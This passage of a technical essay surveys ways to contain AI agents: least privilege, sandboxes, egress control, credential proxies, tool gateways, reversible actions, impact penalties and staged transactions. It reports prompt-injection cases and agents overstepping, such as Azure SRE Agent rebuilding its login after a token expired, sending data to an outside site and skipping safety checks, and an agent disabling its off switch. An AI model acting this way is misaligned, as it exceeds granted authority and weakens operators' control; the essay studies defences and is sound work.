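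Some critics have also attacked a stronger claim than the framework makes. In an essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson wrote that its advocates believe they can effectively guarantee failure rates of 0% for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that the framework doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the safety specification can include a probability of harm. This correction is fair, and the probabilistic shields of 2026 show how such a specification could work. But it doesn't answer the objection about the model, because a proof that the risk is below 1% is also a proof about the model.

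Progress in AI makes this problem more prominent, because it helps more with producing proofs than with knowing what to prove. Ammann acknowledges that as proof search scales up, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. That audit may be manageable for an environment that people have built, such as a payment system with a short list of actions, because the rules are written down and the designer can change the system if it turns out to be too hard to model. But once the agent can write freely to customers or colleagues, the model of the environment has to include how those people might respond.

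Ammann and her colleagues also want to monitor the system while it runs. If observations stop matching the model, the operator would switch the AI off or hand control to a trusted backup. The critic who had been at the workshop called monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because people have good reason to keep checking a model when their guarantee depends on it. A more serious problem is that the warning may come too late. In the corridor with the unmapped ice, the first observation that contradicts the model is the agent's slide from cell 3 to cell 4, and by then no backup controller can be guaranteed to keep it out of the pit.

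## The view that an agent should hold too little authority to do great harm

Security engineers mostly limit what an agent has permission to use, rather than model the world. They argue that an operator can list the agent's permissions and remove some, but nobody can predict everything a flexible agent will try. The operator doesn't need a model of payroll, employees or the agent to know that an agent with no access to the payroll system cannot change anyone's salary.

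Limiting an agent's authority gives a weaker guarantee than a shield does. It restricts what the agent can touch and leaves the operator to judge how much harm somebody could do with that access, but it works in settings that nobody knows how to model. Permissions also tend to grow unless somebody keeps cutting them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance, while the possible damage has grown as more capable agents receive more access. It now routinely gives Claude, its model, enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

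### Least privilege and capabilities

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the standard statement of the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle's main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

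Saltzer and Schroeder combined it with the rule that a system should refuse every request nobody has explicitly allowed. A designer who leaves an action off a list of permitted ones soon finds out, because some program stops working and a user complains. Leaving an action off a list of forbidden ones lets a program do something it shouldn't, perhaps without anyone noticing. The list that missed six of Takashita's eight planted holes had this weakness, because it was a list of forbidden strings.

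A list of permitted actions can be misleading if the permissions themselves can change. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to find out whether a user, O'Hara, could ever access a file, an auditor has to check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. For an AI agent, the same audit would include any script that the agent can edit and that runs with an administrator's rights. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can determine for every system whether a user could ever gain access.

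Systems commonly record permissions in one of two forms. An access control list belongs to a resource and names everyone who may use it. A capability belongs to the user, and Saltzer and Schroeder define it as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular resource. In a system built on capabilities, a user can use a resource only by holding a ticket for it.

With an access control list, the shop puts the refund agent on the list for all 2,000 orders. A customer who has no rights over a neighbour's order can then try to talk the agent into refunding it, which the agent has the authority to do. Security engineers call a program that someone can trick in this way a confused deputy. With capabilities, the shop's login system would give the agent a ticket for one order when that order's customer opened a conversation. The most the shop could lose in one conversation would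 fall from $999,980 to $499.99. The most it could lose across all conversations would still be $999,980, because an agent that eventually talks to all 2,000 customers receives all 2,000 tickets.

### From the sandbox to the gateway

A deployed agent usually has several limits around it, because each one leaves some dangerous states reachable.

The innermost layer is often a process sandbox. A program can calculate by itself, but it needs to make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or use the network. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes how a sandbox checks these calls against a set of rules. The rules might stop a program from changing any file outside one folder. The program can still ruin the files in that folder and read any password in a file it is allowed to open. It also shares the kernel, the core of the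 operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let it escape the sandbox.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, files and running programs. In the version Saltzer and Schroeder describe, the hardware stores the lowest memory address a program may use and the size of the range it may use from there. Only a supervisor program can change those two values. Today the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, does this job. An agent that takes complete control of its virtual machine cannot see the rest of the real computer unless the hypervisor has a flaw. But everything the operator has put inside the virtual machine is exposed to the agent, which can do little work without files or a network.

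The operator supplies files by mounting a folder, which makes it appear inside the virtual machine. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, offers three ways to do this. In read-only mode, the agent cannot alter the originals, but it can copy their contents anywhere it can send data. In read-write mode, it can also change or delete every file in the folder. A third mode permits writing but not deletion, which prevents the agent from emptying the folder but doesn't by itself stop it from overwriting a report with nonsense. The software also has to work out where shortcuts lead before it checks permissions, because a link inside the folder may point to a file outside it.

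Egress control limits what data may leave the agent's environment and where it may go. Usually the operator lists approved internet addresses, and a proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through, blocks traffic to any others. The agent then cannot send customer records to an unlisted address, but it can still use every function of the approved sites, which may include uploading files to a stranger's account. After an outside researcher showed that Anthropic's Cowork could leak files this way, the company began to think of each approved address as a "capability grant".

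An operator can also let the agent use passwords and other credentials without possessing them. Mehta and Agarwal, two Microsoft engineers, describe such a system in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026). Their Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. When a program inside its virtual machine asks for a credential, it receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the machine swaps in the real credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A placeholder for sending code to one repository doesn't work at any other. Neither the agent nor someone who has hijacked it can keep the credential for later. The agent can still send bad code in the one permitted call, and it can still find secrets in ordinary data, such as a password left in a log.

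Short-lived tokens limit how long authority lasts. Cowork's virtual machine gets a token for one session, with narrower permissions than the user's own, and cancelling it leaves the user's login intact. In a banking example from *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a token for sending money covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds, so a thief who finds it a minute later can't use it. These limits apply to each token separately. If the agent can request a new one whenever the last runs out, the operator also needs to cap what the tokens allow in total.

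The outermost layer, the tool gateway, checks the content of each call against a fixed policy. Brooker calls it the single hole in the box. The network blocks all the agent's other traffic, so every action with an outside effect has to satisfy rules such as his $500 limit. The agent can still do anything those rules permit. Brooker adds in a footnote that nobody should be able to trick the tools themselves into unexpected side effects. He thinks cloud services are mostly sound in this respect because their designers already assume that clients may be hostile.

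### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic puts different boundaries around Claude in three of its products. The table lists the worst Claude could do in each if the boundary held and nobody granted an exception or connected an outside service.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the worst agent could damage | What it could not touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The files in that session | The user's computer |
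| Claude Code | A sandbox on the developer's computer | The project folder, and the secrecy of readable files if it gains network access | Files outside the project, except by reading them |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's desktop | The folders the user has mounted | Other files, and credentials in the computer's keychain |

The container used by claude.ai disappears after each session. Anthropic mainly wanted to protect its own servers, and to protect its customers from one another. The drawback is that the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot work directly on the user's files.

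Claude Code would be of little use without access to a developer's files and command line. Its sandbox lets it read files and write inside the project, but blocks network connections by default. Within those limits, the worst an agent could do is wreck the project or leave harmful code in it for the developer to run later. The true worst case is more severe because commands can run outside the sandbox. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt or a tired user's click can get a command past it. Since the developer is part of the agent's environment, the worst case includes anything that could follow a mistaken approval, including much of what the developer could do by accident on the same computer.

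Cowork serves people who may not be able to judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement. In the original design, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception. But any failure during the machine's startup left the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that runs the model outside and kept the agent's code inside. Anthropic says this change had minimal effect on security.

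Anthropic also moved local tool servers, programs that supply the agent with extra tools, out of the virtual machine because some of them have to work with databases or other programs on the real computer. It treats them like any other software that a user chooses to install. This is reasonable, but the worst case now depends on what those servers can do, as well as on what any connectors to outside services can do. Of the three designs, the temporary container limits access to files the most. Yet an agent in a temporary container with access to a company's email could do far more harm than one in a virtual machine with a folder of holiday photographs.

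### Reaching a resource and using it

None of these designs determines what the agent may do to a service it can reach. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) describes an example from an Australian gym. A consumer agent running on Claude was booking a class when it cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked to. It could do this because the gym's booking service didn't check whose reservation a client was cancelling.

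The agent had legitimate access to the booking service, so no sandbox would have prevented this. An egress rule that allows traffic to the gym's address lets the agent do anything the gym's server will do in response to a request. Brooker expects cloud services to check their clients strictly, but this one did not. The agent's operator could have added a rule permitting a cancellation only if the booking belonged to the user. But a gateway can apply that rule only if it has a reliable record of which bookings are the user's.

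*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates several levels at which an operator can cut authority, including which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs a tool, what arguments the call contains, how much data comes back and what authority a sub-agent receives. The gym incident was a failure at the level of arguments, since the agent called the right tool with the wrong booking number.

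Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao enforce the rule for sub-agents with signed tokens. When one agent delegates to another, the new token must name the same action and the same resource. If the parent's token has a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e* and permission for *d* further delegations, the child's values must satisfy

*b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*

Because *d* falls at every step, a chain of delegation must end, and no agent in the chain can have a larger or longer-lived allowance than the agent before it. As with renewed tokens, this doesn't limit the total allowance if a parent can give a full allowance to each of ten children.

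### A policy for each task

A personal assistant might handle thousands of different requests, and no one could write rules by hand for the tool-call arguments each one allows. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for each task and an ordinary program enforces them.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model then proposes three more tools, for reading emails, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts only to that user. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.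 If the agent obeys, its call fails because no rule permits it to send email.

The attacker might also try to fool the policy-writing model into adding that permission. Progent guards against this with a logic solver. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that *P*′ allows nothing that *P* did not. Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval. Without approval, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink. In the example, the three extra tools need approval, and the restriction to one Slack name doesn't.

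Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with attacks planted in the data. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many of their users' tasks as before.

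These figures are impressive, but they barely test the solver's guarantee. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having the system approve every expansion automatically, so the results mainly show that GPT-4o wrote good policies. On AgentDojo, refusing every expansion reduced successful attacks further, and having a person review each policy and expansion reduced them to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such reviews need not be frequent.

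*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee also depends on correct and complete policies. That is a serious condition if the aim is to contain a misaligned model. Shi and colleagues assume an honest user and an attacker who can only plant text. If the model that writes the first policy is misaligned, it could include a dangerous permission, and the solver would not reject it. Progent also doesn't cover harmful text, or attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as steering a shopper towards the attacker's product.

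People can write the rules instead. *AgentSpec* (2025) is a language for writing rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can require the user to confirm any transaction above a set amount. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote policies for AgentCap from descriptions of the tools and tasks, and finalized them before testing. Their gateway also tracks where sensitive arguments come from, and blocks a payment if the recipient's details appear only in text that an outsider could have written.

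With GPT-5.4 as the agent, AgentCap reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 33.2% to zero, and the agent completed about 75% of its tasks under attack with or without AgentCap. With the older GPT-4o, the rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1%. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used tool-call arguments that the policy didn't restrict. Others tried only to change what the agent wrote, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover.

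### Authority that no attack has used

An agent can have a low attack rate and still hold a good deal of unnecessary authority. If it ignores a planted instruction, it never makes the harmful call, so the test doesn't show whether the policy would have allowed that call. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured unnecessary authority directly. They took 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, generated thousands of tool calls that the tasks didn't need, and checked which calls each defence would permit.

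In one task, a landlord's notice raises the rent, and the agent has to change a standing payment to 1,200. Progent permitted that change, but it also permitted changing the payment to 0, to 0.01, or to "12000.0", ten times the correct rent. A defence that checks only the tool's name would also permit all four calls, since they use the same tool.

Sharma and colleagues weight each unnecessary call by the harm it could do. A reversible action that affects only the user has a weight of 1, and an irreversible one that involves money or another person has a weight of 27. Leakage is the total weight of the unnecessary calls a defence permits, divided by the total weight of all the unnecessary calls available. If a defence blocks ten unnecessary reads but permits one unnecessary payment, its leakage is 27/37, or 73%, even though it blocked ten of the eleven calls.

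A simple list of permitted tool names had a leakage of 35.5%, while a list of exact arguments, written from the benchmark's own answers, had a leakage of 0.2%. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5 writing the policies or judging the calls, the five defences ranged from about 8% to 30%. The highest of these was Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges each action without a policy written for the task. Progent scored about 10% when each distinct call counted once. It scored 3.4% when calls counted again at every later step, which is lower because its policy tightens as a task proceeds.

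AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels behind these scores, and Sharma and colleagues assigned the rest by rule. Small differences between defences are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another. But all five score far worse than the exact list, so they still fall well short of least privilege, even on tasks whose correct solution is already written down.

### When the job itself needs great authority

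A perfect policy would still leave an agent with whatever power its job requires. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure SRE Agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, including ones that reconfigure or remove a company's servers. Mehta and Agarwal concluded from a year in production that "if the environment permits it, the agent will eventually do it". They describe four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led to the present design.

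In an early test, the agent's access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site, expired. The agent read the source code of the software that controlled it, rebuilt the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for reuse. In another case, it had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it sent the test image to a free public website that extracts text. Microsoft responded by moving the control software and credentials out of the agent's virtual machine and blocking outgoing traffic by default. Customers may still have to check their settings, because Microsoft's documentation in June 2026 listed unrestricted network access as the default and recommended a more restrictive mode for production.

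The agent also found a customer's credential in a code repository. It repeated the credential in its report on the investigation and stored a copy in its memory, along with a reminder to leave it alone. A placeholder would not have helped, because the credential was in a file the agent was supposed to read. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model sees them.

The remaining incident is the hardest for this approach to address. The agent was instructed to perform five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. After the third check, the logging service failed. The agent recalled an earlier safe shutdown and went ahead. It had the right credential and used a permitted command on a machine it had authority to manage. Removing that authority would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have prevented the agent from doing this part of its job.

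Microsoft currently lets the agent read freely in production, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. The documentation also describes an autonomous mode for customers who have come to trust the agent with a particular kind of incident. An administrator can lend the agent a permission it lacks for a single action, but only if the administrator could take that action personally. This prevents the agent from acting with more power than the person behind the request, which is known as the confused deputy problem, although an administrator of production systems may have a great deal of power to lend.

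If people had to approve every change, they would still be operating the system by hand, so Microsoft is building a guard that allows low-risk changes without human approval. It would assess the command, the target and the evidence, since restarting a spare test machine is much less risky than restarting a server that other services depend on. Mehta and Agarwal say this is the least settled part of their design. Unlike a $500 limit, the guard depends on a judgment about whether the evidence is good enough, and any worst-case bound must include the changes it could allow by mistake.

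## The view that every action should be reversible

Some jobs need so much authority that an operator cannot make an agent harmless by removing permissions, but the operator can still try to make any damage repairable. On this view, an agent may take a wide range of actions as long as recovery is possible from every state it can reach. The reachable set stays large, but the worst-case bound falls because the damage *D*(*s*) counts only the loss that remains after the best repair.

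Making every action reversible is attractive because nobody has to foresee how things will go wrong. If an agent wrecks a project, the developer can restore yesterday's copy of the files, whether the cause was a bug, a misread instruction or malice. The approach fails wherever the agent can reach a trap, a state from which there is no recovery, and a theorem about learning agents shows why an agent that explores thoroughly cannot rely on avoiding traps.

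### Curiosity and traps

Much research on reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without that assumption.

Cohen and colleagues considered an agent that is asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. This is a modest standard, since even an agent trapped in a pit can meet it by doing as well as possible there. Even so, they proved that for such an agent, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that from some point on the agent gets no more recognisable opportunities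 to bring it about. The event could be the agent's own destruction or the deletion of a company's last backup.

The main step in the proof is to show that the agent must try everything. Suppose it tries some course of action ten times, gains nothing and gives up. Its experience is consistent with an environment in which the eleventh attempt brings the highest possible reward forever. An agent with a guarantee for every computable environment must allow for that possibility by making the eleventh attempt, and by the same argument it can never stop. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue.

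These are strong assumptions. The agent has unlimited time and cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. The proof also assumes that no course of action in the agent's real environment would bring near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Today's language-model agents have no guarantee of this kind, and it might not be sensible for an agent to have one. Cohen and colleagues point out that AIXI, a theoretical agent that always makes the best choice given its beliefs, may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

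For a designer, the theorem means that open-ended exploration is safe only where the agent can't reach a trap, a condition that bounded exploration tries to meet. It doesn't predict that capable agents will destroy themselves. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer reach its own destruction, since a person in that position would have lost a great deal of ability. But a designer wants an agent to be incapacitated in this way for certain events, such as deleting the last backup.

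Another response is to let a mentor do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for an agent that can also transfer knowledge between similar states. The agent's lost reward and number of questions both grow more slowly than time, even though some errors are permanent. These results show that an agent can learn safely in such environments, but they rely on a trustworthy mentor and on an agent that asks when it should, so they do not bound what a misaligned policy could do.

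### A way home

People learning a dangerous skill usually keep a retreat open. A beginner with a model helicopter stays low enough to land safely by cutting the power, and a skier avoids a valley that has no lift. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this habit into a definition. Let *s*₀ be the starting state, *T* the moment when somebody recalls the agent, and *δ* a probability that the user chooses. An outbound policy is *δ*-safe if there is a return policy for which

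P(the agent gets back to *s*₀ after following the outbound policy until *T*, then the return policy) ≥ *δ*

Moldovan and Abbeel show that a designer cannot achieve this by marking some states and actions as safe and blocking the rest, because safety can depend on how often the agent does something. Suppose a bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing each time the agent crosses it, and *δ* is 0.8. One round trip succeeds with probability 0.9², or 81%, which is acceptable. Two round trips succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is not.

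The agent also has to know how to return. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an agent that is certain a return route exists but cannot tell which of two routes it is. This is unsafe under their definition, because a single return policy has to work across all the possibilities the agent believes in. An operator who has two backups and doesn't know which one is corrupt has much the same problem.

Deciding whether any *δ*-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It keeps the guarantee but may forbid some safe exploration. In their tests, which included exploring Martian terrain, the method handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

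Being able to return also doesn't prevent an agent from doing harm on the way. In simulations of a Mars rover, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) found that the rover soon stranded itself if it ignored the return journey, but that checking only for a way back was not enough either. The rover's state was essentially its position. If the state omits something that matters, the agent can destroy that thing and still return to *s*₀.

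### Learning to undo

Both of those methods plan with an explicit model of the environment. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had the agent learn the way back from experience instead. They trained two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return everything to the starting position. Before each forward action, the reset policy's value estimate *Q* acts as a check, and the action goes ahead only if

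*Q*(*s*, *a*) > *Q*ₘᵢₙ

In the simplest case, *Q* is the estimated probability that a reset would succeed. If *Q* is too low, the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of hard resets, which require somebody to intervene, by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. A simulated robot that pushed a puck learned its task with half as many hard resets as usual, though somewhat more slowly. Another simulated robot, which ran near a cliff, needed about a tenth as many as usual and performed better. The method could not eliminate hard resets, because a reset policy that is still learning may not recognise a danger.

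Later tests were less encouraging. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) built simulated tasks in which they could vary how much of the environment was irreversible. One was a navigation task with a region that pulled the agent in. At the most severe setting, nearly all agents that relied on learned resets, including those using the method from *Leave no Trace*, ended up trapped. In another task, a robot arm moved objects on a table without outside resets. The share of runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the goals moved closer to the edge. No runs ended this way when the simulator reset the agent at regular intervals.

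Shaik and Venkataraman then added a shelf just below the table, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but the arm could always recover them and no run ended in a trap. This is perhaps the clearest demonstration that a designer can fix the environment without improving the policy. Predicting the trap helped much less. In a harder version, where the object was already sliding towards the edge, a learned monitor predicted falls very accurately, but the arm could not get in front of the object. Even a shield with perfect information about recoverability did no better than no shield.

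### A penalty for closing off options

Researchers have also tried to make agents prefer reversible actions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty for reducing the number of states that remain reachable. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the probability of ever getting from state *x* to state *y* under the best policy for doing so. (Another version also counts how long it takes.) Let *s*ₜ be the present state and *s*′ₜ a baseline to compare it with, such as the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing. The relative reachability penalty is

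*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) × Σₛ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0)

where |*S*| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

Suppose a robot can stand in two places in a room with two vases, each intact or broken. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, all reachable while both vases are intact. If the robot breaks one vase, the four states in which that vase is intact become unreachable, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. If it breaks both, only two states remain reachable and the penalty is 6/8, or 0.75. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the robot could return to the baseline, would be 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to avoid breaking the other.

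The baseline, meaning the state against which an agent's effects are measured, matters as much as the formula. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent that compares the present with the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. An agent that compares the present with a world in which it never acted may collect the reward and then put the vase back to be broken, as it would have been in that world. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step alone, and by including the action's delayed effects.

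Even a perfect measure of lost options would give no worst-case bound, because the penalty only lowers the agent's reward, which becomes

*r* − *β* × *d*

where *r* is the reward for the task and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. With *β* at 30, breaking both vases in one move costs 0.75 × 30, or 22.5, and the agent will do it for any gain larger than that. Krakovna and colleagues intended this trade-off, since an agent that makes omelettes has to break eggs. But the penalty removes no state from the reachable set. A misaligned policy may pursue something other than the reward its designers wrote down, in which case the penalty need not affect its choices at all.

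A capable agent that did care about the penalty might look for ways around it. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent that cures cancer and then keeps the death rate constant by other means, so that the world appears undisturbed. It also describes two agents that share a task. Each reasons that the other would do all the work if it stopped, and concludes that its own impact is almost zero. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, some versions of the penalty led the agent to disable its off switch. The exact penalty also takes too much computation to use in environments much larger than a grid world.

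An impact measure may be more useful outside the agent's objective. Arbital suggests using one to rank a plan's effects by size, so that people can ask about the largest. People can also change the agent's surroundings, as with the shelf. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) studied a method in which a designer looks at samples of an agent's planned behaviour and makes small changes to its environment. If a robot is going to push a dirty box across a rug, somebody can move the rug without giving the robot any information about rugs. They limited the method to undesirable effects that are not catastrophic.

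### Who holds the way back

Suppose an agent encrypts all of a company's files and keeps the only key. The company loses access to its files, but the agent could decrypt them at any time, so it can still return to every earlier state. Relative reachability without a discount for time would therefore record no loss, and a reset policy with access to the key would rate the move as safe.

A repair that only the agent can perform therefore protects nobody from the agent. The repair lowers *D*(*s*) only if people with authority over the files can carry it out even when the agent tries to stop them, using means that the agent cannot remove. Reset policies and reachability penalties were designed for agents that make mistakes, and they do not meet this condition.

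Ordinary backup tools often fail to make an agent's actions reversible. Programmers use Git, a system that records successive versions of a project, to undo bad changes. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent working on the project can delete or overwrite. Git also omits files outside the project and any that the user has set it to ignore. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

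Their alternative, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the computer's real files. It stages every change, holding it in a separate area while the original file stays as it was. After each command, it also saves a snapshot of the staged files, which the agent can inspect and return to later. Only the user can commit the changes to the real files, or abort the session and discard them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they were still staged, awaiting the user's decision. The agent's ability to undo its own work is convenient, but it is the user's control over the commit that limits a misaligned agent.

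The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has a simpler undo command. The software logs a file's contents before each operation and restores them on request. Because this log covers only the agent's own file tools, the software also takes a snapshot of the project at every step that changes files and stores it in a repository separate from the user's own. These copies protect well against mistakes, but an agent with permission to change the folder that holds them could delete them.

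*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) avoids that weakness by splitting the system into two processes. The model runs in one that cannot touch files or run commands. The other, a trusted process, carries out the model's requests and saves a copy of the affected files or records before any action it classes as destructive. The model can reach the saved copies only through requests that the trusted process can refuse. If the system mistakes a destructive command for a harmless one, there will be no copy to restore.

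A system should not rely on a tool's own claim that its effects can be undone. *L3M* (2026), a software framework for agents that extend themselves, determines how reversible a tool's effects are based on what the tool can access. A tool may declare itself less reversible than this, but the system will not start if a tool declares itself more reversible. *L3M* also has a separate class for effects that the software can reverse on its own side but that may already have been observed outside it.

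### One change to a database

For decades, databases have grouped changes into transactions, which they apply completely or not at all. Until a transaction commits, the database can roll it back and restore the earlier values. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends this idea to everything an agent does during a task. The task commits only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the effects or compensates for them.

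Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system of this kind. It mainly handles files, but the shop's orders can illustrate its steps if we suppose that the shop has connected its database in the same way. The shop asks its agent to cancel every order unpaid for 30 days and email the customers. Only 40 of the 2,000 open orders qualify, but the agent's command leaves out the condition about payment, so it would cancel all 2,000.

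Cordon intercepts the command before it reaches the live database and applies it to a staged copy. The agent now sees 2,000 cancelled orders, while everyone else still sees 2,000 open ones. The emails wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each change and email came from, so it can catch an email that contains, say, a summary of a secret file.

When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the staged changes and the waiting emails together against the user's request, the agent's authority and the shop's policy. If the policy forbids a task from cancelling more than 100 orders, the check fails, and Cordon discards the staged copy and the emails. The agent then corrects its command, and this time the check passes.

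| Stage | Live database | Staged copy | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty command | 2,000 open | 2,000 cancelled | 2,000 waiting |
| Rollback | 2,000 open | Discarded | Deleted unsent |
| Corrected command | 2,000 open | 40 cancelled | 40 waiting |
| Commit | 1,960 open, 40 cancelled | Now live | 40 sent |

Before the commit, Cordon writes a list of everything it is about to do. If the computer crashes halfway through, Cordon compares the list with what it finds on restarting, then either finishes the job or rolls it back. But if an email may already have gone out, Cordon does not send it again unless it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed.

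Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks whose dangers were spread over several steps. An agent without protection caused the harmful effect in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the weakness that Cordon addresses, so the result is better evidence that the mechanism works than that it would catch whatever a hostile agent might try. In the shop, a misaligned agent could cancel a paid order along with the 40 unpaid ones and stay well below the limit of 100. Staging gives the shop time to notice, but somebody still has to read the list or write a rule that compares each cancellation with the payment records.

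Deciding when to make a change final is harder when several agents work at once, because a change that looks valid may conflict with one that another agent has started but not finished. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays irreversible effects until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive.

### Delays and compensation

Staging works as long as nothing has left the system. Once the 40 emails have gone out, no rollback will retrieve them. An operator can use a delay window, like the 48-hour wait on refunds, to keep an action reversible for longer. The window has to be longer than the longest gap between checks plus the time it takes to act. Daily checks leave enough time to act within 48 hours, but a refund the agent issues on Friday night, after the staff have gone home, will settle before they return on Monday.

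A delay window is a problem over a weekend because the effect goes through if nobody objects. An approval gate blocks the effect unless someone approves it. In Fokou's system, a request that needs a person's approval expires after five minutes by default and is then denied. If nobody responds, the operator loses some work instead of some money, so a gate is the better choice for effects that would be very hard to repair.

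After an effect has escaped, an agent can only compensate for it with a later action that doesn't restore the earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them. (*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) presents a scheme with five.) Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Deleting a newly created file exactly reverses its creation. A sent email or a booked ticket allows only compensation, such as a correction or a cancellation with a fee. For a settled payment, or the deletion of unique data without a backup, there may be no remedy. Zhai and colleagues stress that a cleverer agent cannot avoid the burden of compensation once it has acted, and that only a change to the tools can do so, for example by putting the irreversible steps last.

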